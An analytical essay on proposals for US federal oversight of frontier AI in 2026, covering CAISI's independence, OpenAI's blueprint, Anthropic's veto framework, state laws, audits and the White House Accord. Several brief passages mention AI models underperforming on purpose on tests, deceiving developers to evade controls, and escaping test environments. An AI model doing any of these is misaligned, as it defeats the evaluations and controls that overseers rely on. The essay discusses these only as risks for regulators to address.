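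Evidence is lacking partly because CAISI has stopped publishing. In June, officials including Cairncross told it to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. People familiar with the matter also told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and the reports were still missing in November. This weakens Ball's argument for CAISI as it exists, because the White House could end the openness he valued with an instruction.

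CAISI also had little say in the June takedown of Anthropic's model. It seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

CAISI has since moved closer to the president. Reuters, citing The Information, reported on October 12 that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could shape CAISI's findings, while others think the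 move could bring the agency more prominence and perhaps more money.

OpenAI's proposals address only some of this. A statute would make CAISI hard to abolish, but a director who reports to a cabinet member is still easy to fire, and the blueprint doesn't propose a fixed term or protection against dismissal. It would also have the White House coordinate CAISI's staffing and resources, which would give the president's aides another way to influence it. The blueprint's best protection is requiring developers to publish the findings themselves. Officials then couldn't suppress the findings by silencing CAISI, as long as the law also required CAISI to give its results to the developer.

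Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI out of Commerce to another department, such as Energy, War or State, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. Energy has the strongest practical case of the three because it has its own national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only commission a study of moving CAISI out of NIST.

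### Methods written with the labs

OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods for measuring RSI together with frontier developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners, using measurements that the developers supply. Khan says this could allow regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Khan argues that a neutral law is in effect an industry regime if it relies on benchmarks written by industry.

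The worry applies to any test, because small technical choices can decide the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt a model makes to break into a practice network has an independent 2% chance of success. The model has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once if the testers allow ten attempts, and a 98% chance if they allow 200. A company that persuades CAISI that ten attempts are realistic has probably kept its model below the threshold, and few people not involved in that discussion would notice.

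OpenAI has a partial answer, since CAISI would be the formal author of the methods and companies would be only one of several groups contributing. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable because the labs have so much of the expertise. But an office with $15 million a year would depend heavily on that input, so underfunding CAISI would also make it easier to capture. CAISI would also have to recruit from the labs, as it did with Burns and Christiano. Khan therefore wants conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period for staff who move between CAISI and the companies, but the blueprint includes neither.

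CAISI's record in 2026 shows much more interference from the White House than from the labs. This is only mildly reassuring about the labs, because CAISI's findings had so little effect on anyone's business that companies had little reason to try to influence them. A mandatory test with published results would give them a strong reason.

Putting the NSA in charge would reduce the risk in one respect, because under the June order the three departments write the benchmark and companies have no formal part in setting the threshold. But companies help design the voluntary framework, and three of the largest edited a draft that the public had not seen. If companies won a lenient rule in the framework, outside researchers would have little chance of spotting it.

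Khan's remedies are published methods, independent validation, and keeping final authorship with the public body. Khan also questions OpenAI's plan to have private assessors certified by CAISI carry out the periodic reviews. There are only about five frontier labs, so government staff could do these reviews, and no reviewer would depend on a fee from the company under review.

Khan would have CAISI revise binding rules through the usual federal procedure of publishing a draft, taking public comments and giving reasons. That makes quiet lobbying harder, but it can take months, and AI benchmarks go out of date quickly. Congress could require the procedure for thresholds and let CAISI replace individual test tasks without it.

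## Deciding whether a test result can stop a release

Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when a model does badly on a test, no matter who runs it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend fixes but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would receive CAISI's findings, decide whether to release the model, and publish the findings and its response to them.

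Requiring a test and blocking a release are separate powers. Broadly, OpenAI wants CAISI to be able to test frontier models and make developers disclose the results, but not to stop a model's release.

An agency can have the power to block a model's release without requiring developers to get approval first. Developers may then release a model unless officials forbid it. The difference matters most when the agency is slow or short of staff, because under an approval requirement every model must wait until the agency acts.

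OpenAI and the White House both opposed an approval requirement in June, though some officials had been open to one a month earlier. According to Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, the *New York Times* and Politico reported that the White House was considering an order requiring government testing and approval. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett then told Fox Business that the order might set out a process for releasing models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The order Trump signed contains no such process.

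### Altman's message to Congress

Altman went to Capitol Hill on June 3 to argue against requiring government approval of AI models. *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters story based on a company statement, reported that he would also ask for more money for the Commerce Department's testing. Companies don't have to change their products after those tests, and Altman wanted to keep it that way. A longer version of the story added that OpenAI wanted the department to hire scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

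The Next Web read the visit as a defence of voluntary review, overlooking the compulsory test in OpenAI's paper. The mistake is understandable, because Altman's message, as Reuters reported it, covered money, staff and approval but not compulsory testing. That same morning, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would push for mandatory evaluations, according to Simple News Channel's copy of the Politico story. Altman's message and the paper are therefore compatible, but a lawmaker who heard only the message could easily have missed OpenAI's support for mandatory testing.

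Lehane also said, "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally." He was talking about evaluations, so "that decision" probably meant whether to undergo a test, which fits the blueprint. If he meant whether to release a model, the remark contradicts the blueprint, which leaves that decision to the developer. Still, OpenAI writes in the blueprint that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation, and a lab that can overrule every test result has a good deal of control over that pace.

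Asked about government approval, Lehane argued that it was too early to discuss, because the government needed a robust evaluation system before it could work out what else to require. According to Claims Journal, he said at the same briefing that he expected the relationship between government and labs to evolve with the technology. The blueprint also allows for change, since CAISI could take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer. OpenAI's opposition to a veto is thus at least partly about timing. However, the company has named no date or event that would reopen the question, so developers could keep saying it is too early for as long as that suits them.

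Rozen pointed out that federal requirements could also reduce OpenAI's profits by slowing releases or forcing product changes while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. This financial interest is a reason to check OpenAI's arguments carefully, but several of them hold up even if the reader doesn't trust the company.

### How a veto could go wrong

The most basic problem is that a test result can be wrong. As an invented example, suppose developers submit 100 models, 2 of which are dangerous, and the test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so blocking every flagged model would stop about 2.7 safe models for each dangerous one.

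Whether it is acceptable to delay safe models in order to stop a harmful one depends on the danger. Delaying three safe, useful models would clearly be worthwhile to prevent an engineered pandemic, but not to prevent a modest rise in spam.

The result also depends heavily on the quality of the test. A test that flagged 5% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones would be useless, and a veto based on it would stop 49 safe models for each dangerous one. This is the best version of Lehane's argument about timing. Khan points out that loss of control and recursive self-improvement have no accepted measurements, and that even the methods for evaluating cyber and biological risks are unsettled. A veto based on those tests could block many releases while preventing little harm. The argument for waiting is weaker for hacking, because testers can watch a model break into a practice network.

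An approval requirement can also delay a release by months even if the agency never finds anything wrong. OpenAI's rule on missed deadlines is meant to prevent this. A power to block releases causes less delay because a release goes ahead unless the agency acts.

Political misuse is harder to prevent with good drafting. An official with a veto could block a model because its developer had criticised the president, or approve a dangerous one because its developer had not. This was a practical worry in 2026, because after Collin Burns's removal from CAISI it would be hard to trust the same White House to judge Anthropic's next model only on its test results.

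OpenAI's blueprint uses the phrase "single institutional gatekeeper" in an argument for letting several organisations test a model. That argument doesn't show that nobody should be able to act on the results. Congress could require several independent evaluations before an agency blocked a release.

A veto would also change how companies behave in testing. One reader of Mowshowitz's post on the blueprint worried that labs would train models to underperform on any benchmark that could cancel a release. Developers would have less reason to keep giving CAISI versions with reduced safeguards if a bad result could block a launch. OpenAI's requirement to publish the findings creates some of the same temptation, but a veto would strengthen it.

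### The limits of publication

Under the blueprint, a developer that disagrees with CAISI can still launch, but it must disclose the findings and may be liable for severe harm. Khan considers this workable for most risks but calls it the weakest point in the design for catastrophes. Khan argues for a veto because disclosure doesn't stop a release that the testers warned against, and a lawsuit after a biological attack or a loss of control "does not undo the event".

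This is persuasive because the usual reason for preferring liability to prior restraint is that money can compensate victims. A company can pay for a data breach but not for a pandemic, and if it went bankrupt, it would not even pay the damages it had been ordered to.

OpenAI has accepted much of the premise. In July, Lehane wrote that a stronger CAISI could shift frontier safety towards "preventing harm before it occurs", instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. Without a veto, CAISI could prevent harm only by persuading the developer. Persuasion will often work, since most developers don't want to release a dangerous product and might fix a flaw as soon as they learned of it. The veto matters when the developer thinks the testers are wrong, or when a rival is about to launch and the fix would take two months.

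Shakeel Hashim, a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that the blueprint is unclear about what should happen if an evaluation suggests that a model is too dangerous to deploy. It also doesn't specify when the developer must publish. If the developer can wait until launch day, nobody outside the company and the government can object beforehand. Congress could require the developer to publish a warning from CAISI a week or two before launch, without technical details that would help attackers. This would give customers, investors and other agencies time to react without giving CAISI a veto.

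### Stopping a model without a veto

Mowshowitz expects officials to act on a sufficiently alarming test result with or without legal authority, and he expects the major labs to "take the hint and cooperate". It is therefore hard for him to object to a compulsory test with a time limit and no veto, since it gives officials the information, which is most of what they need to act.

Events later in June largely confirmed his view. According to an August letter from senators, released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked authority on June 12 to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had to disable both models because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Officials did not disclose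 their security concern at the time. According to the letter, they later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of tricking a model past its safeguards.

The restrictions ended late that month, after weeks of talks and new cybersecurity safeguards from Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's experience was milder, but the company, which had opposed government sign-off in early June, was in practice waiting for it within weeks. Under pressure from the administration, it first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners, then announced the public launch for July 9 after what it called a green light from the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Altman had told employees this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

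A formal veto may still be necessary even though, as Mowshowitz rightly argued, the government could stop a model without one. Officials acted against Anthropic over what they later called a narrow finding, but they might not act on a much worse one if the developer had friends in the White House. Congress therefore has to choose between setting written limits on the power to stop a release and letting officials improvise.

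### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic had proposed written limits two days before the Commerce Department's directive. On June 10, eight days after the date on OpenAI's paper, the company published its *Advanced AI Framework* and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei welcomed the first government actions on AI but worried that they were at least a year behind the technology. He wanted Trump's order to go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios judged that his proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

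Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary page with the same title as the essay, proposes legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Startups below those limits would be exempt, which partly answers the charge about dominance.

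Khan compares the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. The comparison makes Anthropic's proposal sound stricter than it is. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, doesn't ask developers to wait for a certificate. It offers lawmakers a menu, in which an agency could act after finding one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required safety documents or independent evaluation.
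2. The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in use.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic would also tie civil penalties to a developer's global revenue if the developer skips required evaluations or reports. Mowshowitz doubts that fines alone, even of a billion dollars, would be enough at this level, and wants the government to be able to force compliance.

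Much of this power would apply after a launch. A developer would publish a model's safety document when it deploys the model, and broader risk reports every six months. If the first warning appeared in these documents, the model might already have millions of users. The risk reports would also have to cover substantially riskier models that a company uses internally, so an evaluator could catch some dangers before release. But Anthropic's plan is more like a product recall than an approval required before launch, and recalling a model doesn't help if someone has already copied its weights, the files that contain everything it has learned.

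Anthropic also suggests protections against abuse of this power. The agency might have to ask a court for any remedy. In an emergency it could act first, but the measure would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike.

These protections would have made a directive like the June 12 one much harder to issue under the new law. The Commerce Department would have needed a documented violation, and Anthropic could have demanded a fast court review. But the department used an existing power, which Anthropic's plan would not repeal. For the protections to work, Congress would also have to limit the older powers, or officials could use them to bypass the new procedure.

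Barring the agency from using its own judgement also has a drawback. The developer hires the independent evaluator and could choose a lenient one, which could leave the agency with no grounds to act. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign good ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also hopes that a government office could eventually do the evaluations itself, which would bring Anthropic's plan close to OpenAI's idea of CAISI.

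| Design | Is a test compulsory? | If officials do nothing | After an alarming result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | No | The developer may launch. | The developer decides, and the order adds no power to stop it. |
| Blueprint | Yes, by CAISI once it has the capacity | The developer may launch after the time limit. | The developer decides, and publishes the findings and its response. |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes, by the developer, with an independent evaluator | The developer may launch. | The agency can seek fines, a ban on further models, or limits on a released one. |
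| Approval requirement | Usually | The developer must wait. | Officials refuse consent. |

OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on timing than they appear in the table. Anthropic accepts that lawmakers could begin with a lighter approach and revisit it as models and evaluators improve, which resembles Lehane's "first steps". Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has described what the later steps might be. A lawmaker could use that description to write a bill in which CAISI starts without the power to block releases and gains it one risk at a time, probably beginning with hacking, as independent experts validate the test for each risk.

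### Whether OpenAI changed its mind in September

In September, some reporters thought OpenAI had changed its position. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) came out a week after the company released its GPT-6 Astra model. The day before, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) had listed "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. A gate that a model must pass before deployment sounds like the veto OpenAI had rejected in June.

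Both articles covered Lehane's September 9 post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). The only mandatory check it describes is one that OpenAI introduced for its own model, Astra. Before wider use inside the company, the model had to be checked for alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. Lehane mentioned this as an example of OpenAI's safeguards. He did not ask Congress to impose the check on anyone or call for a government power to block releases.

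OpenAI had already asked for a mandatory evaluation in June 2026, and Altman told reporters in late July that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). "U-turn" is therefore also the wrong word for OpenAI's position on binding rules. If OpenAI made a U-turn, it did so between March 2025, when it proposed voluntary testing, and June 2026. In its September post, OpenAI does admit changing its mind, but about some California bills.

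For federal law, Lehane referred readers to the June blueprint and repeated its main elements. His post also made several newer requests. Developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that their safeguards work. If a model broke through another organisation's security during development or testing and reached protected systems or data, the developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing. Lehane also wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. This was more urgent than OpenAI's tone in June, when it had stressed building up CAISI step by step.

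Lehane's most important addition was a call for governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". This goes beyond the blueprint, in which CAISI would inform policymakers about the pace of AI but nobody would set a stopping point. The bars could also apply earlier than a veto on releases, because they cover development itself. But Lehane didn't explain who would decide that a lab had failed to meet a bar, or what would happen if the lab carried on. A safety bar would amount to a veto if a regulator enforced it, but otherwise it would be a published standard that each company applies to itself.

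The post gives some support to both readings. Lehane promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work it could not make safe, as its internal rules already require, which leaves the decision with the company. But he also expected to support bills that "materially raise the safety bar", even if OpenAI would have designed them differently. A bill granting a power to block releases, limited in the ways Anthropic suggested, would test how flexible OpenAI is.

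In his next statement, Altman wrote that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, and added that pacing is not the same as stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*, September 15, 2026). A voluntary slowdown may well make the next model safer, but it leaves the final decision with the developer, as the blueprint did, and OpenAI could end it without asking anyone.

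## Setting duties beyond the pre-release test

A test before launch examines one model at one moment, so OpenAI also wants Congress to put seven continuing duties on frontier developers. Most of these duties already exist in at least one state's law, but the June order imposes none of them. In late September, the White House got six companies to promise similar checks in writing.

### The seven duties

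1. A developer evaluates its models for risks from hacking, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from misalignment and loss of control, and from progress towards RSI. It adds safeguards and explains why the remaining risk is under control.
2. It publishes a safety framework describing how it handles severe risks, and transparency reports on what it did in practice. It may redact trade secrets and security details.
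3. A large developer hires an independent firm every year to audit whether it follows the safety requirements, including its own framework.
4. It reports "critical safety incidents" involving deployed models, such as dangerous behaviour or unauthorised access to sensitive model weights.
5. It protects the weights of unreleased models against hackers and insiders.
6. It does not retaliate against employees who raise credible concerns with managers or regulators.
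7. It faces enforceable consequences for breaking its obligations and stays accountable for severe harms. There would be no "blanket" safe harbor, meaning a rule that shields a company from legal responsibility if it meets certain conditions.

The second duty would change little at the largest labs, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish safety frameworks. Khan considers it the easiest of the seven to set up quickly, since Congress could copy the format of those frameworks, SB 53 or the European Union's code of practice.

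### What the states already require

All three state frontier laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue also exceeds a set threshold. The table mostly follows the comparison in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, wrote in June.

| Duty | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
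|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation and mitigation | Yes, through the framework and reports | Yes, through the framework and reports | Yes, through the framework and reports |
| Published framework and reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Security of model weights | The framework must cover it | The framework must cover it | The framework must cover it |
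| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | No comparable provision | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Enacted | Awaiting signature in June, apparently enacted by August |

The Illinois entry is an inference. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published over the summer, counts three states with frontier safety statutes but doesn't name them, and Illinois is the obvious third.

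OpenAI describes these laws as a consensus. They do agree on frameworks, reports, incidents and fines, but only Illinois requires the independent audit. All of them also have the developer write its own framework, which is a weakness. ARI points out that the laws do not guarantee a framework is any good, so a company can comply by meeting its own low standards.

None of the three laws covers a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. More efficient training can make such models as capable as frontier models, so ARI would have a regulator review the threshold at fixed intervals and eventually replace it with a test of capability.

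The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, the threshold Anthropic suggested for its own plan, a $3 million fine is roughly one day's research budget. The draft House bill would count each day as a separate violation, so a month-long breach could cost about $30 million. Even so, the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the federal penalties might be lighter than the states', because state laws don't clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day.

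### Undefined terms

OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although Khan notes that the duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term. The blueprint lists the fields in which such risks arise, but not how likely or how large a harm has to be. For example, an engineer might warn a regulator that a new model gives slightly better advice on making a toxin than a textbook does. If a court later decided that this was not a severe risk, the engineer might have no protection, and could not have known that before giving the warning.

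Congress could borrow a definition from the states, whose laws describe a "catastrophic risk" in terms of deaths, serious injuries or major property damage from a single incident. The draft House bill drops the words "single incident", so smaller harms could be added together. If a model helped criminals carry out a thousand break-ins, each might be too small to count under the state definition, but the total could count under the federal one.

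The term "critical safety incident" also needs a clear definition. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan observes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report. State laws and the House draft already define AI incidents differently. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the House draft does not require actual harm, but unlike the state laws, it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

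The word "deployed" in OpenAI's version creates another gap, because a developer could argue that a model under test isn't deployed, so there is nothing to report. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Lehane's September request that developers notify the victims of such break-ins fills part of this gap, but does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Khan points out that the developer of such a model cannot observe what happens on other people's computers.

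In October the administration also asked for incident reports. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told labs to report rogue behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force has a lot of influence over the companies, but its demand lacks the legal force of a statute with a deadline and a fine.

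Khan calls OpenAI's refusal of a blanket safe harbor from liability "a stance rather than a standard". Liability usually depends on how a company behaved, for instance whether it was negligent. OpenAI refers only to the severity of the harm, which would leave people with smaller but significant losses without a remedy under the framework. OpenAI also doesn't say what courts should expect of a careful developer. Congress would have to set that standard of care and decide who may sue.

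It would also have to decide how much legal protection compliance gives a developer. The word "blanket" leaves room for a narrower safe harbor, perhaps for a developer whose model had done well in CAISI's evaluation. Under ARI's plan, by contrast, no examination result would create immunity or even a presumption in the developer's favor. That is the safer rule while the tests are immature. Otherwise, a developer could escape responsibility for a disaster because a poor test had failed to predict it.

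### Three checks that are easy to confuse

OpenAI's blueprint contains three separate checks in which outsiders examine a developer.

| | CAISI evaluation | Yearly audit | Technical assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | CAISI | An independent firm that the developer hires | An organisation that CAISI has certified |
| When | Before the public release of a model above the threshold | Once a year | Periodically, at an interval OpenAI leaves open |
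| What it examines | The model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk | Whether the company follows the safety rules and its own framework | Progress towards RSI, internal use of models, security and monitoring |
| Who receives the findings | The developer, which must publish them | Not specified | CAISI |

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it for six months to build a successor, and releases the first model in July. CAISI would test that model shortly before July, when the successor might be half finished. An assessor who visited in March could have seen the internal use as it happened. The auditor would check whether the developer had carried out the reviews it committed to in its framework before internal use. If the developer had committed to none, the auditor might find nothing wrong.

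The draft House bill partly addresses that last problem. It would require large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The organization would check compliance and judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate for catastrophic risks. ARI would permanently leave the judgement about adequacy to the government, because it helps determine what the next set of standards should require.

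Redactions are another weak point in the blueprint. The developer writes the transparency report and decides what to leave out, and Khan notes that the yearly audit would not test whether the report is complete. Khan suggests filing a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator and naming someone to settle disputes over what the public may see. The House draft would give the licensed auditors unredacted material, but they would still need someone to take complaints to.

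### Measuring recursive self-improvement

Internal use, security and monitoring are fairly straightforward to inspect. An assessor can ask who can copy the weights, read the access logs and check whether anyone responds to alarms. RSI is harder to assess because, as OpenAI concedes, policymakers "lack reliable ways to measure progress toward it".

Part of the difficulty is that the obvious measures can give very different results. Suppose, with invented figures, that coding takes up 40% of the time in a research project, and AI then does nearly all of it, ten times as fast. Coding now takes 4% of the original time and the rest still takes 60%, so the project finishes in 64% of the original time. AI does almost all the coding, but the lab's research is only about 1.6 times as fast, which is a large gain but not a runaway one. A policymaker who saw only one of these two measures could easily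 be alarmed or reassured without good reason.

ARI argues that developers have an incentive to keep their internal deployments private, so outsiders can't tell whether automating AI research leads to runaway acceleration or a loop that stalls. It would require quarterly filings modelled on public companies' financial reports, plus an extra filing within four business days of a material change. The filings would rely mainly on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a human examined. Developers' estimates of how many researcher hours AI had replaced would only supplement these figures.

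The share of outputs that staff review is a good measure because it falls as human oversight declines. If staff check 500 of 10,000 outputs, they review 5%, but if output grows tenfold and they still check 500, the share drops to 0.5%. The share of computing power is a rougher measure, since a lab could raise it by running useless experiments.

Khan objects that a duty to monitor something the field can't yet define cannot bind anyone. That is right about a legal threshold for RSI, such as a rule that a developer must add safeguards at a certain level, but it is less convincing against a duty to report raw figures. Congress could require those figures now, and CAISI would have several years of comparable data by the time anyone agreed on a threshold. Without that reporting, the people trying to agree on a threshold would have little to work from except what the labs chose to share.

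### Private assessors or government examiners

OpenAI's yearly audit is as open to evaluator shopping as Anthropic's plan, since the company under audit picks and pays the auditor. The technical assessments would at least require a certified assessor, but Khan says no meaningful pool of qualified firms exists, and ARI agrees that there is no healthy market. OpenAI recognizes this too, since it wants CAISI to certify assessors and give grants to new ones. If a law required the assessments immediately, developers would not yet have any certified firms to hire.

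Khan argues for using government staff instead, largely because there would be few examinations to carry out. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to examine. With about five frontier labs, yearly visits would total five a year, and even the House draft's six-monthly schedule would require only ten. Government examiners could also use classified information more easily.

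The number of examinations rises quickly if each has to be thorough. ARI lists five areas of risk, including hacking and automated AI research, and says a developer may need several firms to cover them all. Examining five labs in five areas would take 25 examinations per round. ARI's later phases would assign two examiners to each area, bringing the total to 50. Khan accepts that a hybrid could make sense as the number of models and internal deployments grows.

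ARI proposes such a hybrid in three phases:

1. The government conducts every examination, with a standing team for each developer's safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.
2. Once a designated official certifies that enough private capacity exists in an area, the developer also has to choose an accredited firm, which works alongside the government.
3. Two accredited firms examine each area, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. The government still does a share of the examinations itself.

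Fees would go through a fund that the regulator administers, and firms would have to rotate. ARI would also cap the share of revenue that a firm could get from any one developer. In such a small market, the cap would have to be set carefully, because a firm that worked only for five labs would get at least 20% of its revenue from one of them. A cap below 20% would force it to find other kinds of client.

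CAISI is currently too small to conduct these assessments itself, and they would require the same scarce experts as the pre-release tests. Its examiners would also be federal employees, who are not independent of the president, as CAISI's staff found in 2026. Certified private firms would be slightly more independent, but under OpenAI's plan they would report their findings to CAISI, so officials could still withhold the results unless Congress required a public summary.

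On balance, Congress should start with government examiners for the technical assessments, because there are few labs and much of the material is secret. Private firms are better suited to the yearly compliance audit, since checking whether a company followed its written procedures is closer to the work they already do. But the regulator should assign the firm and pay it from pooled fees.

### Duties on the government

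OpenAI also recommends several steps for the government itself, three of which directly affect developers. The administration already favoured one of these, at least in part, and had begun a narrow version of another.

The first is the ban on federal use of frontier systems without a "recognized safety evaluation". It would cover government-owned systems and devices and, in sensitive settings, any product that relies on an unevaluated model, such as an office program with another company's chatbot built in. The June order contains no such ban. Khan considers purchasing one of the more enforceable tools in the blueprint because the government controls it fully and needs no new authority. But Khan worries that agencies might end up buying from a short list of established companies, particularly if a startup has trouble getting an evaluation.

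Under the missed-deadline rule, a developer could still launch without a finished test, but the ban would stop federal agencies from using the model unless it had another recognised evaluation. A developer with government customers would therefore want CAISI to finish the test. OpenAI doesn't make this connection, which depends on an evaluation standard that nobody has written.

The second step would give developers legal certainty when they share safety information with each other. Khan reads this as a request for protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The June order's clearinghouse already encourages companies to coordinate on software flaws, so the administration favoured some sharing. Existing legal protections for sharing information about cyber threats mostly cover narrow facts, such as signs that an attacker has broken in, but OpenAI also wants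 to share evaluation methods and best practices. Five competitors discussing those can end up agreeing on when to release models, so a statute would have to define which discussions are permitted.

The third step is to tighten controls on exports of advanced chips. Khan describes this as a "track already in motion", since the Commerce Department already runs the controls and no new standard is needed. This step matches existing policy most closely, although running export controls doesn't mean the government wants stricter ones. OpenAI asks the government to close known loopholes but doesn't name them.

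### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document in which the companies accept four layers of checks. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them; the White House's later statement names SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI. According to Mascellino, the layers are:

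- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

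The accord's four layers overlap a good deal with OpenAI's first and third duties. The June order's review covers only hacking and begins when a developer asks for it. The accord is more ambitious in that it also covers biological and chemical risks and applies its controls during training. It adds a board committee, which OpenAI's blueprint doesn't require. But none of the layers includes published reports, whistleblower protection or a fine.

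The findings also go to different people. Under the accord, the external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The board may well act on a bad report, but customers and Congress might never hear of it. The blueprint has certified assessors report to CAISI and requires the developer to publish the results of the pre-release evaluation.

Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In a Brookings Institution article, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The voluntary accord also covers only the six companies that signed it, and Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, which is closer to OpenAI's position than anything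 in the June order.

The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative by unanimous consent. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked the request by objecting. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and wanted a role for "independent judges". Cruz was working with members of both parties on a separate bill about catastrophic AI risks.

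Warner's co-sponsor Brian Schatz asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. The accord doesn't resolve this concern, because each company decides how demanding its controls are, and one that sets a strict standard may lose time to a less strict rival.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. Each company agreed to do three things by December 31: form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it would introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitment to a board review is less firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" have a committee meet by January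 31.

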